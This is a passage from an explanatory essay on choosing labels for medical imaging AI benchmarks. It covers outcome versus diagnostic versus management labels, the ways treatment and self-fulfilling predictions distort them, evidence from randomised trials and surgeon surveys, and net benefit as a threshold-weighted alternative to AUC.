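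Anastasio blames incentives and data for the shortage of outcome studies. Reviewers can easily recognise a better benchmark score, while studies of outcomes need long follow-up and access to several kinds of hospital record. Obermeyer has also had trouble getting data. Hospitals store X-rays with the radiologist's reading, but seldom with a record of the patient's pain. Allegretto reports that Obermeyer told his 2023 audience it had taken several years just to acquire the data for a study of heart tracings.

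Better access to data would help, but a model that predicts prognosis can still be badly misleading about response to treatment, and vice versa.

### How treatment changes the label

Whether a patient recovers depends partly on what doctors did after they saw the image. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among patients in hospital with pneumonia, so that doctors could identify low-risk patients who could safely be treated at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had often treated them intensively and they had done well. Sending them home would have deprived them of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

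A hypothetical example shows how this affects a benchmark. A hospital sees 1,000 patients with pneumonia on their X-rays. Doctors send the 200 with extensive pneumonia to intensive care and treat the other 800 on an ordinary ward.

| X-ray finding | Patients | Care given | Deaths recorded | Deaths if all had ward care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive pneumonia | 200 | Intensive care | 12 (6%) | 60 (30%) |
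| Limited pneumonia | 800 | Ward | 64 (8%) | 64 (8%) |

The hospital's records contain every column except the last. A model trained on them would learn, correctly, that patients with extensive pneumonia die less often. On a benchmark with "died" as the label, this model would have an AUC of 0.52. A model that ranked extensive pneumonia as more dangerous would have an AUC of 0.48, worse than guessing, even though doctors need that ranking to choose whom to send to intensive care. If the hospital relied on the higher-scoring model and moved the 200 "low-risk" patients to the ward, 48 more people would die.

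An advantage of the diagnostic view is that a label of "extensive pneumonia" would not have this flaw, because the treatment comes after the image and cannot change what it shows.

Developers have tried several ways to account for treatment, and van Geloven and colleagues show how each can go wrong. One is to give the model the patient's treatment as an input, as a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke does. It gives a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication a five-year risk of 11%, which drops to 8% if the user changes the entry to "no medication". This is probably because doctors prescribe the medication to people who have had high blood pressure, and the model had no record of their earlier readings, not because the medication raises the risk.

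Another approach is to use only patients who received the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies included only patients on ECMO, yet the main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such data cannot show how the same patients would have fared without it.

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to predict the outcome both with and without the treatment. Researchers can sometimes estimate both outcomes from ordinary records, but they have to assume they have accounted for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. That is a strong assumption when much of what a doctor notices at the bedside is never recorded.

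The knee study is less exposed to this problem because participants reported their pain at about the time of the X-ray, which left little time for treatment to affect it. Painkillers could still have improved some of the scores.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Many patients have no outcome to use as a label. For example, doctors biopsy only the lung nodules that worry them, so a benchmark of biopsied patients leaves out everyone whose nodule looked harmless. If its builders include those patients and count them as healthy, every cancer that doctors missed becomes a wrong label. Either way, the labels depend on the expert judgement they were supposed to replace.

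Some outcomes also need measurements that hospitals rarely make. *Medical imaging in immunotherapy response evaluation* (Cui, Piao and Zhang, 2026) discusses cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. In some patients, tumour growth appears to speed up after treatment starts. Oncologists call this hyperprogression and typically define it as growth at least twice as fast as before. Measuring it takes a scan from some time before treatment, another just before the first dose and a third during treatment.

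Many archives lack the earliest scan, so nobody can assign the label to a large share of past patients. Some researchers have used substitutes, such as early treatment failure combined with a marked increase in the amount of tumour, but these do not measure a change in how fast the tumour grows. Cui and colleagues also note that many patients get worse before a scheduled follow-up scan and never have it. The missing patients are therefore likely to be sicker than those who remain in the data, and a benchmark that drops them will make the disease look milder than it is.

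### Who does badly and who benefits

Medical researchers distinguish between prognostic information, which indicates how a patient will fare, and predictive information, which indicates who will benefit from a given treatment. An outcome label alone provides only prognostic information.

Cui and colleagues describe a model that used CT scans from 976 people with advanced lung cancer to predict survival on immunotherapy. Clinical data alone gave a C-index of 0.70, and adding the scans raised it to 0.75. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by survival, so adding the scans corrected a net five pairs in every hundred. Cui and colleagues consider this gain statistically respectable but clinically modest. They write that it does not by itself justify starting, stopping or switching an individual patient's treatment.

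Even a perfect C-index would not be enough to decide who should get a drug. One patient might live 6 months without the drug and 18 months with it, while another would live 36 months either way. A model that predicts longer survival for the second patient ranks the two correctly, whether or not either takes the drug. But only the first patient benefits from it, and a doctor who gave the drug to the people with the best predicted survival would give it to the second patient instead.

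Prognosis can still be a good guide to treatment if the treatment reduces everyone's risk by about the same proportion. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke prevents ten strokes among 100 people with a 20% risk, but only one among 100 people with a 2% risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues made this assumption in their blood-clot example. The assumption needs support from evidence about the treatment, however accurately a model predicts outcomes.

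### Predictions that make themselves true

Once doctors act on a model, its predictions can change the outcomes that researchers later use to check it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre therefore treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though radiotherapy works better on their tumours than on the slower-growing ones the centre still treats.

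This can look like success. Suppose a centre treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. After six months, 70 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive, and a model that predicts survival from growth rate has an AUC of 0.65. If the centre then stops treating the fast group, and six-month survival falls to 20 in that group but stays at 70 in the slow group, 20 more patients die. The model's AUC nevertheless rises to 0.75, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

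van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is more than a curiosity. In their setting, if doctors treat only patients with a good predicted outcome and the treatment never makes survival less likely, the AUC will stay the same or rise after they start using the model. When doctors instead begin treating high-risk patients with something that works, the AUC falls, because the patients whom the model flagged no longer do so badly. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

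Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed ones. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, 20% of them will have the outcome. A model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it has not helped anyone, because the doctors either did not change any patient's treatment or changed it only where it made no difference.

The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody. Most hospitals are much more complicated, but similar loops can arise there too. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma. Doctors who predict a poor outcome may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. The prediction looks correct in the outcome data, even if the patient could have recovered. *Feedback loops in intensive care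 unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that leads doctors to withhold ECMO from some transplant patients because their predicted survival is below 10%. If the technology later improved enough to save such patients, nobody would find out.

### Learning who benefits from randomised trials

Supporters of outcome labels can reasonably answer many of these objections by using outcomes from randomised trials. Because chance determines who gets the treatment, the treated and untreated groups should be alike at the start, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the treatment. According to van Geloven and colleagues, ordinary prediction methods can estimate a patient's risk under each treatment without extra causal assumptions only if the data come from trials. But trials tend to be small, and their strict entry rules exclude many of the patients doctors see.

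The ArteraAI Prostate Test, a commercial product, shows what this approach can achieve. It uses microscope images of a prostate biopsy and clinical data, which makes it pathology rather than radiology, but the labelling problem is the same. The decision is whether a man having radiotherapy for prostate cancer should also have a few months of hormone therapy, which suppresses the male hormones that help the cancer grow. Hormone therapy lowers the risk of metastasis and death on average, but it can reduce quality of life and cause other health problems.

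Spratt and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, built a model to identify the men who benefit from hormone therapy. The data came from 5,727 men in five large randomised trials. They kept one trial, NRG/RTOG 9408, for validation. It had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy, and 1,594 of them were available for the analysis.

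In *Catalyzing Precision Medicine*, the model classed 543 men (34%) as positive. Among them, hormone therapy cut the hazard of distant metastasis, the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body, by about two thirds (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63). Among the 1,051 men (66%) it classed as negative, the therapy made no significant difference (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.43).

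The effect was significant in only one group, which is not enough to show that the model is predictive, because that pattern can arise by chance even when a treatment works equally well in both groups. The proper check is an interaction test, which compares the two effects directly. The ratio of the hazard ratios is 0.34/0.92, or 0.37. Working back from the published intervals gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.78 and a *p*-value of about 0.009. A difference this large would be unusual if hormone therapy worked equally well in both groups, so this is fairly strong evidence that the model predicts benefit.

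The evidence that men in the negative group gain nothing from hormone therapy is weaker. Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men with intermediate-risk cancer did not benefit from it. But the confidence interval for the negative group runs from a 41% reduction in hazard to an increase. The trial could not rule out a worthwhile benefit for these men, although it showed that they probably gain less than the positive group.

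To score a model like this, researchers also have to group the men in the trial by the model's output and compare the two arms within each group. They cannot calculate an AUC for benefit, because each man either had hormone therapy or did not, so nobody can label him "benefited" or "did not benefit". An ordinary imaging benchmark, with one correct answer per image, cannot support a comparison between arms.

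Other prostate models show how easily prognosis is confused with predicting who will benefit from a treatment. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer*, a 2025 statement from a working group of the German Society of Radiation Oncology, describes the hormone-therapy model as predictive, mostly in intermediate-risk cancer. It also lists a study of 318 men with more advanced disease, in which a similar type of model identified those at higher risk of metastasis (hazard ratio 2.33). The result is useful for prognosis, but because all the men received long-term hormone therapy, it cannot show which of them could have done without it.

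More recent assessments of ArteraAI are favourable but cautious. *Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* (2026) simulated 15 years of follow-up for 71-year-old men with intermediate-risk cancer. Compared with giving hormone therapy to every man in the less favourable part of that risk group, using the test saved $12,296 per man and added 0.01 years of life in full health, or about four days. The benefit is therefore mostly financial. The simulation relied on data from NRG/RTOG 9408, so it does not independently confirm that the test works.

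*Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a June 2026 review, calls AI pathology models of this kind promising but not yet fully ready for deployment. Researchers often test them on stored samples from completed trials, and these samples may not reflect how ordinary laboratories prepare and scan tissue.

An Australian trial called ASTuTE is studying how the test affects decisions in practice. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, August 2026) reports interim results. The trial's protocol, *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker*, presents the test as a way to inform decisions that doctors and patients make together. That seems right even if the model is as good as its developers hope, because men with the same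 result will weigh the possible benefit against the side effects differently.

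## The view that the treatment decision should be the label

A management label records what doctors did or should do for a patient, such as refer, operate or monitor, and a model scores a point when its answer matches the label. Benchmark builders can often assign this label without waiting years for an outcome.

The main argument for management labels is that they measure how often a model recommends the right treatment. A hospital needs to know this if the model is going to advise on surgery, and a score for spotting fractures is only indirect evidence of it. Scoring against management labels also avoids penalizing a model for mistakes that would not have changed anyone's care.

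A treatment label can also reward a model for using patient-level factors. The label "displaced" is the same for a fit 70-year-old and for someone who is dying, so a model gains nothing on a diagnostic benchmark by reading the patient's notes. Suppose that, of 100 patients with a displaced hip fracture, 80 would do best with a joint replacement and 20 with something else because of their health or wishes. If the X-rays don't help distinguish the two groups, a model given only the X-rays can score at most 80%, by always answering "replace". A model that also reads the notes could score 100%. The 20-point gap shows how far the label "displaced" is from being decision-sufficient.

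This argument matters more as models take over more of the work. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) describe a shift from single-task models to agents that handle complex clinical workflows. An agent that orders the next test is choosing an action, even if no one has scored its choices. They want benchmarks to cover clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output, so even a perfect management label would cover only part of the evaluation.

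### Referral from retinal scans

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes an early model with management labels, built by the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The model reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina. Its main output is one of four referral categories that Moorfields used: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

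The system's first network turns the scan into a map of tissues, signs of disease and image faults. A second network, trained on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, uses this map to estimate which diseases are present. The most urgent disease it detects determines the referral.

To label the test set, the team reviewed the records of 997 other patients and determined each patient's final diagnosis and best referral, using information that doctors had obtained only after the first visit. The label therefore records what should have happened, so a model gets no credit for repeating a mistake that a doctor made at that visit.

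Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same patients twice, at least two weeks apart. In one session they had only the OCT scan, as the system did, and in the other they also had a photograph of the back of the eye and a summary of the patient's notes.

The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5% of patients, or about 55 people. With the scan alone, the two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's, and the other six experts did significantly worse. When the experts also had the photograph and notes, they improved and five came close to the system, but it still did significantly better than the other three. The system never assigned a patient who needed an urgent referral to observation only. Clinical experts also assigned penalty points to different kinds of diagnostic error, and the system had a lower average penalty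 than any of the eight experts it was compared with.

This is strong evidence that the system could sort patients as well as good specialists. The experts' improvement suggests that the scan alone leaves out useful information, although the experiment cannot show whether the photograph or the notes helped.

Management labels also suit referral unusually well, as they do triage, because the disease largely determines how soon a specialist should see the patient. The system bases its referral on the most urgent disease it finds, so the 5.5% error rate is probably close to what a diagnostic benchmark would have shown if it had grouped diseases of equal urgency together.

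### Management questions in recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks try to cover more of a patient's care, but public image collections often lack the necessary labels. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBenchAgent*, describe a group of language-model agents that builds benchmarks from collections of annotated images. To check the agents' plans for breast imaging, the researchers drew up their own list of tasks. They divided the work into eight phases:

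- checking what kind of image it is and whether it is valid
- describing the breast tissue as a whole
- finding lesions
- describing them
- diagnosis
- standardised assessment
- management and integrated reasoning
- writing the report

They then included a task only if the annotations in three public collections supplied a clear right answer. This left 21 tasks, none of them about management. The nearest task was choosing the BI-RADS category, which is closely tied to the choice between monitoring and biopsy. The best of 12 models chose correctly 40.7% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing.

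One of the three collections records patients' ages and symptoms. When other language models proposed tasks based on this information, Fu and colleagues counted the proposals as errors, because a model cannot read symptoms from an ultrasound image. That is reasonable if the task is to predict the symptoms. For a management question, the model would instead be given the symptoms along with the image and asked what to do next.

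Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTumorVQA*, get around the shortage of labels by computing the answers with a program. Radiologists outlined the organs and lesions and identified each lesion's type, which gives the program its input. The benchmark has 476,000 questions about 9,262 abdominal CT scans, and two of its 42 question types concern surgery. The program counts a cyst as resectable if its volume is above 3.0 cm³ (about 1.8 cm across if the cyst is round). It classes a pancreatic tumour as "resectable", "borderline resectable" or "unresectable" based on the tumour's location and how far it wraps around nearby blood vessels.

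Such answers are easy to produce, consistent, and open to checking by other researchers. Chen and colleagues say that their rules simplify the published criteria and are for evaluating models only. But even a perfect rule for tumours would not determine whether to operate. "Resectable" means that a surgeon could remove the tumour, which is mostly a question of anatomy. The decision to operate also depends on whether the patient is fit enough and wants the operation, and the program uses neither fact. For cysts, "resectable" seems to mean large enough to be worth removing, and whether removal is worthwhile depends even more on the patient.

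The benchmark groups management questions with ten other types under "medical reasoning", so the scores are only a rough guide to how well models handle management. Gemini-3-Flash, an earlier-generation general-purpose model from Google, scored 33.9%. Two radiologists each scored 44.0% on a smaller sample, and a small model trained on questions from the same program scored 64.0%.

This does not mean that the small model is better than a radiologist at deciding what to do about a tumour, because the questions largely test whether a model can obtain the right measurements and apply thresholds to them. Many of the answers depend on exact values, such as whether the spleen is larger than 314.5 cm³, which is very hard to judge by eye. Qwen3.5-9B, another general-purpose model, scored 27.4% from the images and 59.1% when Chen and colleagues gave it the measurements and no image.

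In *OpenMedReason*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) come closer to a decision about a real patient. They used a language model to write questions about images in biomedical articles, including questions about clinical decisions. Decision questions usually come with a longer account of the patient, which must not reveal what the image shows, so a model should need both the account and the image. A small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 47.1% across all types of question, and 78.5% after training on the team's material. The right answer to each question is the one the article supports, so it is only as good as the decision the article describes. Published cases are also probably more unusual than the ones most doctors see.

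### A rule that turns a bone into an operation

A shortage of specialists makes automatic treatment advice especially attractive. Migayo, Kaijage and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced multi-class object detector for bone fracture diagnosis with prescription recommendation*, had this in mind when they trained a network on 4,014 X-rays of arms and legs from two Tanzanian hospitals. Radiologists marked the fractures, and an orthopaedic surgeon added treatment recommendations. The team's scheme is short enough to give in full. (The paper abbreviates the implant for the upper thigh as FAD, which probably stands for fixed-angle device.)

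| Broken bone | Upper third | Middle third | Lower third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh | FAD | Nail inside the bone | Plate |
| Lower leg | Plate | Nail inside the bone | Plate |
| Upper arm | Plate | Nail inside the bone | Plate |
| Forearm | Plate | Plate | Plate |
| Any impacted fracture (one piece driven into the other) | Cast | Cast | Cast |

The best version of the network had an F1 score of 96.0%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Anyone who knows which bone is broken, in which third, and whether the fracture is impacted can read the treatment label from the table, so the score mainly measures how well the network recognises these three things, rather than how good its treatment advice is. If a program computes a management label from a diagnostic label, two patients with the same diagnosis will always get the same treatment, whatever else is true of them.

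In this scheme, everyone whose fracture is not impacted has an operation. Migayo and colleagues write that their rules also take account of displacement and the number of fragments, but the table includes neither. It also omits age, frailty and the patient's wishes. They assume that the patient is an adult, the nerves and blood vessels beyond the fracture are intact, and any open wound is not among the most severe. These assumptions exclude some patients for whom the scheme would be wrong, but the remaining adults still differ greatly. The study's fracture statistics include 65 people aged 65 or over with a broken thighbone. Under the table's rules, none of them would get a joint replacement, even for a displaced fracture of the femoral neck.

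Migayo and colleagues acknowledge that the rules "do not produce clinical recommendations" and present them as a way to check the network against categories that experts assigned. That is a fair use, although the paper's title suggests a more ambitious one.

The recommendation for the lower third of the forearm is the easiest to examine because several randomised trials have compared plates with casts for broken wrists. Under the scheme, every patient with a fracture there gets a plate unless the fracture is impacted.

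### What 151 surgeons chose for broken wrists

Labels from clinicians who consider the whole patient should be better than labels from a table, provided the clinicians choose well. In *Surgeon Preferences and Outcome Predictions for Displaced Distal Radius Fractures*, Burgert, ter Meulen and colleagues (2026) tested how well surgeons can predict the results of their treatment choices for fractures at the wrist end of the radius, one of the two forearm bones. They showed 151 Dutch surgeons and surgical trainees the profiles of 16 patients aged 65 or over from DART, a trial that had randomly assigned people to surgery or a cast. The researchers therefore knew how each patient had fared, and no surgeon's judgement had determined the treatment.

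Each profile had X-rays from before and after doctors set the bone. It also gave the patient's age, sex, dominant hand, smoking, diabetes, steroid use, frailty score and wrist function before the injury. The surgeons chose surgery or a cast. They then predicted how much worse the wrist would be after a year under each treatment, as measured by a patient questionnaire scored from 0 (perfect function) to 100. An increase of no more than 11.5 points counted as a good outcome.

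The 151 surgeons made 4,832 predictions, one for each of two treatments for each of 16 profiles. Each patient had received only one of the treatments, so Burgert and colleagues could check only half of the predictions (2,416). The surgeons were right 51.5% of the time, about the same as chance. Hand and wrist specialists did no better than other surgeons (52.0% against 51.2%), and trainees did as well as fully qualified surgeons.

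The table shows the results for the four groups of patients. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the share of surgeons who expected a good outcome from the treatment the patient received.

| Treatment and actual outcome | Preferred surgery | Expected a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, good | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Surgery, poor | 42.0% | 47.3% |
| Cast, good | 49.0% | 21.9% |
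| Cast, poor | 62.4% | 14.7% |

Surgeons expected a good result from surgery about as often for patients who did badly as for those who did well. Among patients treated with a cast, they were slightly better at distinguishing those who would do well from those who would do badly, but they were pessimistic about nearly all of them.

The surgeons' preferences look more sensible than their predictions. They favoured surgery more often for patients who did well after it, and for patients who did badly in a cast. This is possible because a surgeon can know which treatment is likely to be better without being able to predict how either will turn out. But there were only four patients in each group, and nobody knows how any of them would have fared with the other treatment. One patient, whom 93.4% of the surgeons would have put in a cast, was assigned to surgery by the trial, and the wrist score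 worsened by 60.5 points. The surgeons may have been right, or a cast may have been just as bad. Another patient had a cast, which 78.1% of the surgeons preferred, and got 51 points worse.

The survey's main limitation is how Burgert and colleagues chose the patients. They took the four best and four worst outcomes from each arm of the trial, expecting extreme cases to be easier to tell apart. Such cases may instead be harder to tell apart, because extreme results often involve luck. Two of the four patients who did badly after surgery had a recorded complication, and complications are hard to foresee. Half of the profiles also had poor outcomes, whereas most patients in ordinary practice do well. The 51.5% figure therefore does not estimate surgeons' accuracy in their own clinics. Its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 37.0% to 65.9%, because there were only 16 patients.

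The surgeons also never met the patients, and several said they missed knowing the patients' treatment preferences, activity levels and hobbies. A benchmark built from written profiles would lack the same facts, even though including them is one of the main reasons to use management labels.

A benchmark would also have to handle disagreement among surgeons. For 10 of the 16 patients, fewer than 70% of the surgeons chose the same treatment. If the majority's choice were the label, the average surgeon would score about 71%. The Dutch guideline considered the position of the bone unacceptable in all 16 cases, yet the share of surgeons who preferred surgery ranged from 6.6% to 89.4% from case to case. They were clearly responding to something beyond the guideline's category, whether finer details of the fracture or facts about the patient.

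### One fracture on three continents

Surgeons' choices also depend on where they work. Buyukayten and colleagues cite an international survey of 483 spine surgeons about A4 (complete burst) fractures in patients without nerve damage. In South America, 52% of surgeons recommended surgery, compared with 46% in Europe and none in North America.

If benchmark builders took a majority vote on each continent, the label would be "operate" in South America and "do not operate" in Europe, although opinion on the two continents was nearly the same. A model that always recommended surgery for these patients would score 100% on the South American benchmark and 0% on the North American one.

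Labels from hospital records can have the same problem. *Which is the Superior Thoracolumbar Injury Classification Tool?*, a systematic review, describes one institution that operates on both A3 and A4 fractures to keep the spine's forward curve from worsening. A model trained on its records would learn to recommend surgery for A3 fractures, which the Dutch doctors in the study by Buyukayten and colleagues usually treated without surgery.

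### Better ways to make the labels

A panel is the usual remedy for one doctor's quirks. De Fauw and colleagues used the majority vote of their eight experts when they tested whether the system could find several diseases in the same eye. But a panel cannot correct a mistake that most of its members share. In the wrist survey, the majority of surgeons correctly predicted the outcome for only 7 of the 16 patients, slightly worse than the average surgeon alone. Most surgeons were too pessimistic about casts, so the majority was wrong about all four patients who did well in a cast. A panel from several continents would at least reveal disagreements like the one over A4 fractures.

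Benchmark builders could take labels from guidelines instead. The labels would then be the same in every hospital, and anyone could look up the reasons for them. This should work well where a guideline makes a firm recommendation, but guidelines often leave difficult cases to the doctor, as the AO Spine system does for A4 fractures without nerve damage.

In such cases, a benchmark could accept both "operate" and "do not operate" as correct. That would be fair, but the question would then do little to separate good models from bad ones. It might be better to make "either, depending on the patient" the correct answer and mark down a model that confidently recommends one treatment. A doctor would probably learn more from an answer that leaves the choice open than from one that recommends a single treatment. Experts can also give each possible action its own reward, as researchers have done for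 skin cancer.

Labels from randomised trials would depend least on opinion, but trials can be inconclusive or disagree, as they do for broken wrists in older people. *Cost-effectiveness of cast treatment vs. surgery in elderly patients* (ter Meulen, van Dongen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of DART, which had 138 participants. After a year, wrist function was 6.0 points better in the surgery group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 points worse to 14.1 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to accept casts if they could rule out a disadvantage of 14 points, which they narrowly failed to do. The trial also did not show that surgery was better at one year, although surgery had clear benefits in the first months.

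The answer also depends on how researchers analyse the trial and whose costs they count. When ter Meulen and colleagues filled in missing data statistically for their economic analysis, the interval ran from 0.7 to 10.0 points in favour of surgery, and casts now met the 14-point standard. Casts saved the health service about €3,100 per patient, but patients in casts needed more help from family and friends, so the total cost to society was almost the same. Ter Meulen and colleagues conclude that surgery looks like the better option for society. A benchmark builder who counted only the health service's costs could reasonably choose "cast" from the same data.

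Other trials add to the uncertainty. *Comparison of surgical and conservative therapy in older patients* found better wrist function after surgery in people over 65 with certain fractures that extend into the joint. *Conservative management versus volar plating for dorsally displaced distal radius fractures* found no significant difference in function after a year among people over 60, although the cast group had more complications. *Surgical fixation with K-wires versus casting in adults*, a British trial with 500 participants, also found no significant difference after a year, but it tested wires instead of plates and included younger adults. Differences in the fractures, the implants and the patients' ages may explain some of the disagreement.

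Even a conclusive trial usually estimates the average effect across its participants. If benchmark builders turned "no difference on average" into the label "cast" for every older patient, they would have another rule that ignores differences between patients. To label frail and active people differently, they would need trials large enough to compare the effect of surgery in each group. Only 19 people in DART scored high enough to count as frail.

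Researchers have planned a trial of the choice that divided the 483 surgeons, whether to operate on burst fractures of the spine. *Study Protocol for a Randomized Controlled Clinical Trial* describes a comparison of surgical and nonsurgical treatment in patients without nerve damage. It notes that no treatment recommendation exists for these patients when the ligaments and bone at the back of the spine are also intact. A clear result would give benchmark builders a label that does not depend on which continent's surgeons they ask.

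## Weighing errors by their consequences

A benchmark with management labels needs a right treatment for every patient, and doctors often disagree about what that is. Decision analysts suggest keeping the diagnostic label and changing how much each error counts. Hardly anyone thinks a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are equally bad. If a doctor can say how many unnecessary biopsies she would accept to find one cancer, researchers can use her answer to weight the errors in the score, with the images and labels they already have.

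### From the treatment threshold to net benefit

The usual score of this kind is net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced for prediction models in medicine in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, which applies net benefit to AI in breast screening, traces the formula itself to an 1884 paper by Peirce.

It follows from the treatment threshold in the first section, *T* = *H*/(*B* + *H*), with *B* for the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* for the harm of treating a healthy one. Suppose doctors treat everyone a model flags. Among *n* patients, the true positives (TP) each gain *B* and the false positives (FP) each lose *H*, so the average gain per patient is

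(TP × *B* − FP × *H*) / *n*

Few doctors could put a number on *B* or *H* separately. Dividing by *B* leaves only the ratio *H*/*B*, and rearranging the threshold formula shows that this ratio equals *T*/(1 − *T*). Therefore

Net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *T*/(1 − *T*)

A doctor who would treat at a 10% chance of disease accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts against a model one ninth as much as a true positive counts for it. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 cases per 100 patients and treating nobody unnecessarily. Missed cases do not appear in the net benefit formula, but each one lowers the number of true positives. A useful model must have a higher net benefit than both treating everybody and treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

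*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example of 100 men with raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. Doctors could biopsy all 100, or only the 72 who also have a high level of a second marker. The last column of the table is calculated from the same counts.

| Strategy | High-grade cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit at *T* = 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
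|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 25 | 75 | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.063 |
| Biopsy if the second marker is high | 22 | 50 | 0.194 | 0.164 | 0.095 |

Biopsying everyone is better below a threshold of about 11%, and using the marker is better above it. Researchers usually plot net benefit against a range of thresholds in a graph called a decision curve.

Someone has to choose the range of risk thresholds to evaluate. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. The study therefore needs to cover thresholds from 5% to 20%, and results at 60% are irrelevant.

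The calculation can also include the harm of the test itself. If a model needs an MRI scan that patients would not otherwise have, researchers ask how many scans they would be willing to do to find one cancer if the scan were perfect. If they would do 30, they subtract 1/30, or about 0.033, from the model's net benefit.

### Why AUC cannot do this job

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, but a doctor who uses a threshold also needs the probabilities to be right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by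 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but every woman's estimated risk would be 1% or less. Surgeons using the 10% threshold would then offer conservative surgery to every woman, including those with cancer.

With its real probabilities and a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the benign ones. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. At this threshold, that small gain is equivalent to sparing 13 of every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any cancers.

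Real models can give inaccurate probabilities. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy, of which the one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) gave somewhat inaccurate probabilities. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) cite the same research team's finding that using a biopsy model was worse than giving every man a biopsy, because the model underestimated the risk.

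Even when a model's probabilities are perfect, its AUC does not measure how much harm each error does. For a yes-or-no test, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the second marker in the prostate example has an AUC of 0.61. That AUC is the same for a doctor with a threshold of 10%, who should ignore the marker, and one with a threshold of 20%, who should use it. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

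### The label can still be wrong

Net benefit corrects the weight of each error, but the label still determines what counts as an error. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a lesion, and 40 of those lesions need treatment. Model A finds 90 of the lesions, including 35 that need treatment. Model B finds 75, including 39 that need treatment. Each model also flags 90 patients who have no lesion. With a threshold of 10%, the results are:

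| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: lesion present** | | |
| True positives | 90 | 75 |
| False positives | 90 | 90 |
| Net benefit | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| **Label: needs treatment** | | |
| True positives | 35 | 39 |
| False positives | 145 | 126 |
| Net benefit | 0.019 | 0.025 |

Model A scores higher on the lesion label, and model B scores higher on need for treatment. This is because 55 of model A's "true positives" are lesions that should be left alone, which count as false positives under the treatment label.

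Decision curves for the two labels would favor different models at every threshold. On the lesion label, model A has the higher net benefit because it finds more lesions than model B with the same number of false positives. Model B has the higher net benefit on need for treatment, where it has more true positives and fewer false positives.

Adjusting the threshold to allow for lesions that don't need treatment still leaves model A ahead on the lesion label. If 40% of lesions need treatment, a 10% chance of needing treatment corresponds to a 25% chance of having a lesion. At a threshold of 25%, the net benefit on the lesion label is 0.060 for model A and 0.045 for model B. The adjustment gives every lesion the same average value, but the important difference between the models is in which lesions they find.

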